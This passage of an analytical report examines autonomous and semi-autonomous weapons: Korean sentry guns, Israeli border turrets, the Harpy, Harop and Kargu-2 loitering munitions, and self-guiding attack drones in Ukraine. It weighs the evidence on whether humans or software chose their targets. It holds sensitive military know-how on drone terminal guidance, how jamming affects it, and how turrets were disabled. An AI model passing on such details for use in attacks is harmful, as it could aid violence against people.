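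The version that South Korea tried out in 2010 therefore most likely needed an operator's approval to fire. An earlier prototype may have had an automatic mode. Lin and colleagues wrote about the "SGR-A1" and the brochure describes the "SGR-1", so the two sources may describe different versions. Software that can keep a gun aimed at a person needs very little more code to fire it, and nobody could tell from looking at the turret whether Samsung had added that code.

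### Trials and service

In March 2007 The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* passed on reports that the robots would be in place later that year. According to *Infantry* (2008), from the military news site StrategyPage, a year-long test ended that autumn and South Korea halted the plan because the sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. StrategyPage gives no source for this.

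The next trial is better documented. The US military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported in July 2010 that South Korea had installed armed robots at the end of June and would operate them experimentally until the end of the year. Operators controlled them from a nearby command centre just outside the zone's southern boundary. According to an extract posted by a forum user, Summer Wine (2010), as *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ*, officials refused to say how many robots there were or where they stood. A defence ministry spokesman said two robots had been combined into a single unit, and Army Technology placed the trial at one guard post. The only number on record is therefore one unit, although Stars and Stripes wrote of "a number of" robots.

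The gun's later history is unclear. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational, but in 2017 SIPRI listed the gun as already retired, without giving a date or reason. SIPRI also says that South Korea tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan but never fielded it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. That is consistent with a trial just outside the boundary. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) still describes unmanned gun towers along the zone, but it calls them "new" and dates their installation to 2010, so some of the text is probably old. The army now seems to be interested in unarmed machines. *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall* (Shin, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is considering robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics.

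None of these accounts mentions an SGR-A1 firing at a person.

### The Super aEgis II

The South Korean company DODAAM finished developing the Super aEgis II in 2010. It has a heavier 12.7 mm machine gun and can reportedly lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. There is much less doubt about its automatic mode. According to SIPRI, DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning people through a loudspeaker. Prospective customers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. SIPRI's source is a 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin, *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep*.

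DODAAM then gave the gun three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In another, the gun fires on its own while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, it fires without supervision. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the password mode. The company is the only source for this and had an interest in reassuring people, but customers who had asked for the safeguards would probably choose that mode. Like the firing key on the Vincennes, the password guards only against an accidental or unauthorised shot.

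The safeguards are settings, so a customer can change them later. According to StrategyPage (2020), DODAAM will modify most of them on request so that the software can fire at what it detects. Under the Pentagon's directive, the gun would count as autonomous whichever mode the customer chose.

SIPRI reports exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns protect air bases and other important sites. StrategyPage says instead that South Korea's army bought most of them for the DMZ, and that one failed in combat there. In May 2020, four North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post. The South Koreans tried to return fire with a remotely controlled 12.7 mm gun, but it failed because of a "system problem", so they fired about 30 rounds from smaller weapons. StrategyPage may be wrong about the model, as it also dates the gun's introduction to 2015, five years later than SIPRI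 does. If it is right, this failed attempt is the gun's only publicly reported use in combat.

StrategyPage adds that people have entered the prohibited area around some exported guns, but that it is unclear whether a gun in automatic mode has ever hit anyone. It would be easy to take this as a good safety record. If a gun has faced $n$ people it should not shoot, and has shot none of them, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

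$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After ten such encounters the gun could still be shooting 26% of the people it should spare, and after 100 encounters 3%. The number of encounters, $n$, is not public for the Korean guns. It may be zero in automatic mode, which DODAAM says no customer used. A record with no shots could mean that the operators judged well, that the guns were switched off, that hardly anyone came near, or that the army did not disclose what happened.

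### Recognising a person, and a surrender

According to SIPRI, sentry guns recognise people chiefly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. A commando, a refugee and a farmer all walk at about the same speed and give off about the same heat. The software may be good at telling a human from a deer, but the sensors don't collect the information needed to identify the human. By contrast, air defence crews can identify a missile fairly well from its speed and course, and can at least query the IFF transponder of a friendly jet that flies like one.

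A spoken challenge is the closest equivalent to IFF for people, and silence is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply, because the person may be deaf, terrified, out of earshot or unable to understand the language. DODAAM was also reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms. Uniforms are an unreliable way to identify an enemy, though, because a commando can change clothes and a North Korean soldier who defects will probably arrive in uniform.

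Surrender makes the problem harder. The laws of war protect a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, so a person can suddenly stop being a lawful target without looking much different. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises both arms. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of a test in which a man playing an enemy soldier surrendered to it. No error rate for this feature is public, and a test with a cooperative volunteer leaves out difficult cases, such as a wounded man who cannot lift his arms or a refugee carrying a child.

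A sentry gun may detect a person long before its camera can show what that person's hands are doing, though a better lens would help. If the camera spreads a view two degrees wide over 640 pixels, a person 3 km away is about ten pixels tall. That may be enough for detection, but an arm 10 cm thick covers less than one pixel. At 800 metres the arm is a little over two pixels thick.

Samsung's engineers avoided most of this by having the SGR-A1 treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. Velez-Green defends the choice, arguing that the zone contains no civilians and that most North Korean refugees leave through China. But the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the zone. The bigger problem is that the route most refugees take has little bearing on whom the gun detects. StrategyPage says most of the people detected crossing are North Koreans trying to escape. If so, the presumption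 is wrong in most of the cases where it would apply, much as Patriot's broad criteria were badly suited to a sky full of friendly jets. It makes more sense during an invasion, when nearly everyone coming south would be a soldier.

Velez-Green accepts that an operator with a veto probably could not save the first people the gun wrongly shot, and could only switch it off before it shot anyone else.

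Lawyers disagree about whether an army could lawfully leave a sentry gun in automatic mode. SIPRI describes one camp that considers it unlawful because the gun can't tell civilians from combatants, and another that would allow it where nobody expects civilians to be. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can fully carry it out when switching a weapon on. On that view, a general presumption about who enters the DMZ would not be enough. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls for a ban on all systems of this kind that target people.

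### Israel's guns around Gaza

Israel's Sentry Tech guns, made by state-owned Rafael, date from 2007. The army placed them in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the Gaza border. The system detects a person and alerts an operator, who takes over, looks through its cameras and decides whether to fire. The operator can also speak a warning. SIPRI found no reports of an automatic firing mode. Israeli newspapers have reported that operators killed Palestinians with these guns, but without a public list of shootings, outsiders cannot work out how often operators misjudged someone.

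Hamas began its assault at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, according to the Middle East Institute. Small drones dropped explosives on some of the gun turrets and on the generators of communications towers, while snipers fired at surveillance cameras and jamming cut off the army's southern Gaza headquarters. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that such drones sell for as little as $6,500 and that the border fence had cost $1 billion.

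Much of the evidence about the turrets comes from Hamas's own videos. C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say* describes one that appears to show a drone's munition blowing up a machine-gun turret on an observation post. The Jerusalem Post also reports footage of an attack on a post that had a remote machine gun. Hamas had reason to publish only its successes, so the videos are good evidence of the method but don't show how many guns Hamas disabled.

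A gun that needs an operator's approval to fire is useless once the operator loses its video feed or control link, so attackers can disable it without damaging the turret. An automatic mode might have kept some guns firing after the towers lost power, though not those whose cameras or turrets Hamas had destroyed. But the guns still working would have fired at anyone crossing the fence, including the Israeli hostages Hamas was taking into Gaza that day.

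## Harpy, Harop and the Kargu-2 report from Libya

A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a warhead. Unlike a sentry gun, which waits for someone to come within range, it flies out and circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on it. The Israeli Harpy searches for radars and can attack them without an operator. The later Harop sends video to an operator, who picks the target. A 2021 United Nations report does not establish that a smaller Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacked soldiers in Libya by itself, although it led news outlets around the world to suggest this.

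### How Harpy hunts

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists its weight as 114 kg, its range as 200 km and its endurance as nine hours. It launches from a canister, usually on a truck.

Before launch, an operator programs Harpy with an area to search and the frequencies of the radars to attack. Harpy flies to the area by itself and circles. When its seeker detects a signal that matches a stored frequency, Harpy dives at the source. If the radar shuts down in time, Harpy breaks off the dive and goes back to circling.

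The last human decision therefore comes at launch, up to nine hours before the strike. Harpy's operators choose the area and the kind of radar but not the particular radar, which makes Harpy an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the Red Cross's. IAI advertises that operators need no prior intelligence on the target's location. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* contrasts Harpy with HARM, an American anti-radiation missile whose speed and direction of approach are predictable. Harpy threatens any radar in its area for as long as it stays in the air.

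In the fire-and-forget version, the radar's crew has more control over the dive than the side that launched the weapon, because the crew can stop the attack by switching the radar off. This still helps the attacker, since a radar that stays off for hours can't guide missiles at aircraft.

Radars are relatively safe targets for a machine, because civilians don't operate air defence radars. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) makes a similar point about armoured vehicles. According to Defense Update, Harpy attacks any "hostile" radar, but it identifies only the type of radar from the frequency, so its stored list can't distinguish enemy radars from friendly ones if both sides use the same model. The seeker also can't detect people near the antenna. During a nine-hour flight, a mobile radar could move from an empty field into a village, and nobody would check the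 target before Harpy dived.

### What Harop's operator decides

An IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* said that Harop replaced Harpy's radar seeker with a camera and put a human operator "in the attack loop". When used as a semi-autonomous weapon, Harop flies itself to a holding area, and an operator in a control shelter watches its video, selects a target and orders the attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives without further steering, but the operator can call off the dive.

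IAI's smaller Mini Harpy has both kinds of sensor and, according to Watts and Bode, can work either way.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Last human decision | Who or what can stop the dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Matches radar signals to stored frequencies | Launching it into a chosen area | The radar's crew, by switching off |
| Harop | Sends video to an operator | Choosing the target, then letting the dive continue | The operator |
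| Mini Harpy, with an operator | Detects a radar signal or sends video | Approving the target, then letting the dive continue | The operator |
| Mini Harpy, autonomous | Detects a radar signal | Launching it into a chosen area | No operator needs to be involved |

The operator can control Harop only while the radio link works. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises immunity to satellite navigation jamming. This immunity helps Harop stay on course but does not protect the link that carries the video and the operator's commands.

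### Strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh

Harpy's combat record is hard to find. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat", and the Harop brochure uses the same words, but neither names a war or a target. Some reports also call Harop "Harpy-2", so an account of a Harpy strike may be about Harop. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has used weapons like Harpy in autonomous mode.

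Harop's use is better documented, mostly from Nagorno-Karabakh, the region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for decades. Massis Post reported that during four days of fighting in April 2016, a cameraman for RFE/RL's Armenian Service filmed a drone diving behind the crest of a hill. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) reports that the drone had Harop's distinctive shape and that a loud explosion followed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Karabakh a New Theater for Drone Warfare* calls this the first reported combat use of such a drone.

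Armenia said the drone had hit a bus full of volunteers and killed seven of them. Its defence ministry spokesman, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, had given different accounts on the day. Armenpress' *Azerbaijan shells the bus of Sisian volunteers* quotes him as saying that artillery hit the bus and killed five. ANCA's *Azeris Attack Bus Carrying Combat Volunteers, Killing 7* (2016) reports that he attributed seven deaths to a rocket fired from a drone. That would rule out Harop, which carries no rockets and destroys itself in the attack. The final version may be correct, since early reports from a battle often change as better information arrives. The footage is good evidence that a Harop attacked something that day, but the hill hides the impact, so it is weak evidence that the drone hit the bus.

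Bode and Watts quote a 2018 *Time* article suggesting that the seven people killed in the strike on the bus may have been the first "ever to be killed by a killer robot". They say nobody can judge this without the details of the strike. If Harop worked as IAI describes, an operator selected the bus on a screen.

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions much more heavily in the six-week war of autumn 2020. Using SIPRI's arms transfer data, Bode and Watts estimate that it had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all Israeli designs. It seems to have used them first against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. One video from October appears to show a Harop destroying an S-300 air defence radar. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign policy adviser, called the Harop "very effective", though he had an interest in saying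 so.

It is not known how much of the damage Harop did. Researchers at the open-source site Oryx listed the tanks, launchers and other equipment that Armenia lost, but their list does not identify which loitering munition made each strike. Azerbaijan was also using Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which return to base after an attack. Its defence ministry posted strike videos daily and showed them on big screens in Baku, but it had little reason to include misses.

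One account from 2020 conflicts with IAI's description of Harop. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, says Harop then "picked up the radar signal" of the batteries that tracked the biplanes, and dived. Harpy attacks this way, but IAI says Harop has a camera instead of a radar seeker. Perhaps other equipment located the radars and an operator found them with the camera, or perhaps some Harops carry a radar seeker that IAI does not advertise. The first explanation seems more likely because it requires no secret hardware, but outsiders can't tell which mode Azerbaijan used without records from the control shelters.

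### What the UN report says about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It weighs 7 kg and can fly for about 30 minutes, up to 10 km away. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's internationally recognised government fight the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was investigating violations of the arms embargo on the country, and its passage on the Kargu-2 comes from a section on how smuggled weapons had changed the war.

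According to the passage, after the government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack targets "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

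The Panel did call the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon, so journalists did not invent the idea. But because the Panel used the word "or" in listing the weapons, its sentence would be true even if every attack on the retreating troops had been carried out by Bayraktar TB2s, which Turkey had also supplied and which people fly by remote control. The phrase "without requiring" a data link also leaves open the possibility that a Kargu-2 may still have had one, with an operator watching. The passage gives no date, place or number of drones for any Kargu-2 attack. Accounts that put the attack in March 2020 seem to have taken the date from the announcement of the offensive.

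It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph of the report has a sentence beginning "These suffered significant casualties", but "these" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which the previous sentence is about. The Verge, in an article that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, took the casualties to be Haftar's troops. Some of the Pantsirs' crews may well have died, but the Panel doesn't say so, or say which drones hit the Pantsirs. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

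The Panel's evidence would have made autonomy hard to establish anyway. A footnote to the section lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, published studies, the Panel's own analysis and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the experts worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. It asks how, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio links, they could have known that the drones were flying with full autonomy. Whether they were mattered less for the Panel's purpose, because supplying a Kargu-2 broke the embargo whichever mode its users chose.

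### The headlines and the maker's reply

The report is dated March 2021, but most of the coverage came about two months later. In headlines collected by Bode and Watts, NPR described a drone with "a mind of its own" that was used in combat, and Gizmodo wrote that the age of autonomous killer robots "may already be here". The New York Times was more careful, writing in its headline that the drone "may have acted on its own". But its article, copied in the AI Incident Database, cited the report as saying that a Kargu-2 "was used as soldiers tried to flee", and that sentence did not mention the other drones that might have been responsible.

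Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* went further, stating that the Panel's report had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. Its quotation from the report replaces the ordinary armed drones and the "or" with an ellipsis, so that one of the Panel's two possibilities appears to be the only one.

STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. A company spokesperson called the UN information "speculative, unverified". In a 2018 video, however, STM had advertised both "autonomous and manual modes", and *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the company's earlier claim that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". After the UN report, STM dropped "autonomous" from its description of the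 drone as a weapon and stressed that an operator carries out the strike.

Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed its language rather than the drone. That seems right, but the old advertising proves less than they suggest. If a person has to enter the target's coordinates, that person has chosen where the drone will strike, so the advertising is compatible with Güleryüz's denial. The denial is harder to reconcile with STM's claim, reported by The Independent, that the Kargu used machine learning to classify objects in order to "select and engage targets". Güleryüz also said that the software could tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. A drone that can do this and steer itself into a target has most of what it needs to attack without an operator.

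An autonomous attack in Libya is plausible, because the Kargu-2 may have been capable of one and the Panel's confidential sources may have known more than the Panel published. But no public evidence identifies a strike in which the drone's software chose the target.

### A survey of 24 designs

For their 2023 report, Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions to find out how common such capabilities were. The munitions were made in countries including China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Bode and Watts relied on brochures, official statements, press reports and social media.

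| Feature | Designs, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automatic navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Described as having software that recognises targets or objects | At least 8 |
| Described as using AI in targeting | 2 |

The last two are the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Most makers said an operator had to approve each target, and most of the designs reportedly let the operator abort an attack. Elbit, which makes the SkyStriker, said an operator could abort until two seconds before impact. Bode and Watts nevertheless concluded that the munitions they examined "appear to have a latent capability" to find and strike targets without further human intervention. They called for a binding treaty requiring a person to assess each target in real time and banning machine learning in targeting.

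The trend towards smaller weapons aimed at people is well supported, and it matters because a person is much harder to identify than a radar. The evidence for a latent capability is thinner. Only about a third of the designs had reported recognition software, and following a target that an operator has marked is a much easier task than choosing one. (Harpy is not among those eight, because it needs no image recognition to find a radar, so the count also misses the clearest case.)

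Bode and Watts also worry that a munition with a range of 50 km could strike anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. That is a good objection to a weapon that chooses its own targets, but if an operator chooses the target on video, the range only determines how far away that target can be.

The sample describes what companies designed more than what armies use. It includes South Korea's Devil Killer, which never found a customer, and Britain's Fire Shadow. Watts told a House of Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the British army cancelled plans to send Fire Shadow to Afghanistan in 2012 because of doubts about its reliability, and that the project ended with a loss of £95 million. Watts and Bode call their entries indicative rather than definite, and say they cannot know whether armies have used the automatic features.

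### Proving who chose the target

Watts told the Lords that outsiders generally cannot determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous, because they can't verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. Wreckage can reveal the model, the sensors and whether the drone had a radio, but the same parts are used whether the drone attacks autonomously or under an operator's control. In April 2020 a photograph from Libya showed the dismantled body of a Polish Warmate loitering munition. The manufacturer confirmed the identification, but outsiders still don't know who operated it or whether it was ever used in an attack there.

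Video shot from the ground also can't show whether a person or software chose the target. Once a SkyStriker's operator has picked a target, which an Elbit official described as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", software takes over the flying, so the dive looks the same either way. If a drone destroyed itself but footage from its own camera survives, it must have sent the pictures by radio first. That means the link was working and a person could have been watching, but the footage doesn't show whether that person did anything.

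Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. Let $A$ mean that software chose the target, $H$ that a human did, and $E$ be a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the attack was autonomous, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the attack was autonomous before seeing a film of the dive should still think 10% afterwards.

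A radio intercept would help more, but its value would still be limited. Suppose, using illustrative percentages throughout, that investigators recorded no control signal in the last minute of flight, and that this happens in 95% of autonomous attacks. Suppose it also happens in 30% of attacks where an operator chose the target, because of jamming or because the drone no longer needed the link once it had locked on. The chance that the attack was autonomous would then rise from 10% to about 26%. A missing signal is good evidence that nobody could have called off the dive, but it doesn't show whether an operator started it.

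The best evidence would be the mission file and a log of the operator's commands. Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown because the ship recorded which buttons its crew pressed and the US Navy, which owned the tapes, held an inquiry. A loitering munition's log, if it has one, would normally be in its control station, which stays with the army that launched it. In Libya that army had good reason to keep the log private. Turkey did not even give the UN Panel detailed answers about the weapons it was suspected of shipping.

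## Attack drones that steer themselves in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine launch large numbers of drones that can steer themselves into a target after a pilot has chosen it. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from Ukraine. This evidence is still better than any published about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because Ukrainian investigators have recovered drones with no radio link and say they have read the software. The most serious case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which killed three civilians.

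### Why jamming pushed both sides towards onboard guidance

The most common attack drones at the front are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the nose camera. The commands and the video both travel by radio, so a jammer that blocks either signal can leave the pilot unable to control the drone or see where it is going.

Portable Russian jammers protect a tank or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. A drone that enters this area loses contact with its pilot in the last seconds of its flight, when steering matters most. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's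 drone forces, said that the country's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

A hill or building can also block the radio signal as a drone descends. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck travelling at 80 km/h moves about 45 to 65 metres. Software on the drone avoids both problems because it works directly from the camera.

The alternative to onboard guidance is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact, but its weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry. Onboard guidance avoids that weight, but the pilot no longer controls the drone in the last part of its flight.

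### From the pilot's lock to the impact

Drone makers told CSIS that a system called VGI-9 was among the most widely used in Ukraine. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN, so that Russians who capture the drone can't use its targeting. The pilot then flies towards the target area by hand while the screen shows the signal strength. If jamming gets bad, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed area.

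When the pilot finds a target, they lock on to it and the software takes over the steering. While the radio link holds, the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If the link drops, the drone completes the attack alone.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar add-on called TFL-1, a camera and small computer that cost about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the object in the picture, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline. According to RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in Le Monde, TFL-1 steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that a newer drone with the company's guidance could lock on from up to 1,000 metres, and that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike.

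These are semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, since a person selects the particular target. The pilot approves the attack by locking the drone onto the target. How long the pilot can still call it off depends on the distance and the jamming. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a drone that locks on at 500 metres needs 20 seconds to arrive. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot has eight seconds to call off the attack, and nobody can stop the drone for the remaining 12. Locking on at 1,000 metres would give the pilot 28 seconds, but the target would look half as large when the pilot chose it.

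Some of the evidence that the lock survives a lost signal comes from video that Russians intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video feed that shows the drone holding its lock and continuing after it lost contact. The Russian receiver was presumably close enough to pick up the picture when the pilot no longer could.

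Other add-ons look for targets too. According to CSIS, the ZIR module detects tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry and civilian cars and can lock on from a kilometre away. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, quoted a user who said that the software might mark a target with a little square before the pilot even saw it. If the pilot then confirms the target, the drone is still semi-autonomous, but the pilot is approving something that a computer found and that they can barely see. Their role is closer to that of a Patriot crew than to that of a pilot who picked out a tank.

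### Lancet and Molniya

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) identifies the Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, as the first Russian drone in the war with software of this kind and dates its introduction to the second half of 2023.

Bode and Watts listed the Lancet as reportedly using AI in targeting, but its crews describe a more limited role for AI. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a reconnaissance drone normally finds the target, and the ground crew selects it and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One operator said that in the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS connects this with IRRA, software that ZALA sells for civilian drones that look for fires and faults in energy installations.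 The similar names make the connection plausible but don't prove that the two programs are the same.

ZALA has also said that Lancets hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet's path looked more like that of a drone flown by a person than one flown by a computer. Footage of a dive is weak evidence of which was steering, and these specialists had some reason to play down a Russian weapon.

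The Molniya is a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages. The first versions cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. According to CSIS, all the mass-produced versions carry basic lock-on software. It follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a bus. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. The most common type of guidance on Russian drones is therefore probably also one of the simplest.

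### How often they hit

The best-known figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees said that terminal guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* reports a more cautious claim by two manufacturers. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports an early trial in which every drone launched hit its target.

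| Source | Without terminal guidance | With it | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, general comparison | 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
| CSIS, pilots at the front | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Operators |
| Censor.NET | No figure | 2 to 4 times as effective | Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law, which make the drone and its guidance |
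| UAS Vision | No figure | 10 hits in 10 launches | Early tests of TFL-1 |

The companies sell the modules, and the military organisations want money to buy them. CSIS says that several interviewees agreed on its main figures, but it doesn't give the number of launches, so they may all have heard the same estimate. A drone that hits 74% of the time would score ten out of ten in about one in 20 trials of ten attacks, so a perfect score is weak evidence of a higher hit rate. If skilled pilots tested the new modules first, their results should be compared with the 30–50% hit rate that skilled pilots achieve without the modules, and the gain would be much smaller.

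A larger problem is what counts as an attempt. A drone has to get close enough to lock on before the guidance can help:

$$P(\text{hit})=P(\text{lock})\times P(\text{hit}\mid\text{lock})$$

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 40 of those hit. The maker can truthfully report a hit rate of 80%, counting only the 50 that got close enough, while the unit's commander sees 40% of all launches hit. If 15 of the 100 would have hit without guidance, guidance has multiplied hits by about 2.7, which is within the manufacturers' claim. For 70–80% of all launches to hit, at least that many would have to get close enough to lock on. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get quadcopters with this software within range of a target. Cruise control may since have helped more of them get through.

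Self-steering probably improves hit rates, because a drone that keeps steering after losing its link to the operator should hit more often than one that doesn't. How much it improves them in ordinary use is uncertain, and the 70–80% hit rate seems more likely to apply to drones that locked on to a target than to all drones launched.

### Lost locks, decoys and the turn to cable

In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. The software may have been following a patch of contrast, which would explain the failure. The Institute for the Study of War quotes the manufacturer as calling the technology "raw" in May 2025. He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones.

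The camera explains part of this. If it spreads a 90-degree view over 640 pixels, a truck six metres long is only about four pixels wide at 500 metres. A zoom lens or better camera would capture the truck in more pixels, which may be how newer models can lock on from twice that distance.

Sources disagree on whether these drones can hit moving targets. Makers advertise hits on vehicles doing 80 km/h, and a soldier who tested TFL-1 told Le Monde that it could track a moving target from 400 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says such drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". Both accounts may be true if they describe different models or different conditions, such as a vehicle on an open road and one that turns behind trees.

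CSIS says recognition software can identify decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys and camouflage among the causes of the software's errors and says developers have to keep retraining it. With the simpler lock-on, the drone will hit a dummy tank if the pilot marks one.

Partly because of such problems, both sides put more effort into fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025. A Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on them. According to EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, says units are instead choosing autonomous guidance because fibre is scarce. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells autonomous guidance, but the shortage gives units a good reason to buy it whether or not it works as well as fibre.

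### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases and hit bombers on the ground. Ukraine said drones that lost their signal used AI to find and strike their targets, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

This describes a fallback, so it doesn't show how many drones used it. The security service released footage from some of the drones' cameras, so those drones still had a working link and a pilot could have been steering them.

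The word "find" is also ambiguous. If a pilot had already marked a bomber when the link dropped, the drone only had to keep tracking it. If the drone searched the airfield for any aircraft that looked like a bomber, software made the final choice, although people had chosen the airfield and the type of aircraft. A parked bomber is among the easiest targets for such software because it is huge, has a distinctive shape and does not move. Even if the software worked perfectly that day, that would be weak evidence of how well it would work on a street full of vans.

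A few days earlier, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, had announced a "mothership" drone that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone was, because it was still being tested. Some of Ukraine's most successful long-range drones were less automated than the one Fedorov described. The Lyutyi, which reportedly made up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew much of its route by itself, but CSIS found that operators mostly guided the final approach by hand.

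### V2U, a drone that searches

The evidence that a Russian drone chooses its own targets in regular use is strongest for the V2U. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025). It carries a warhead of about three kilograms, a camera, a laser rangefinder, stored images of the terrain and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence called the V2U's ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" its key feature.

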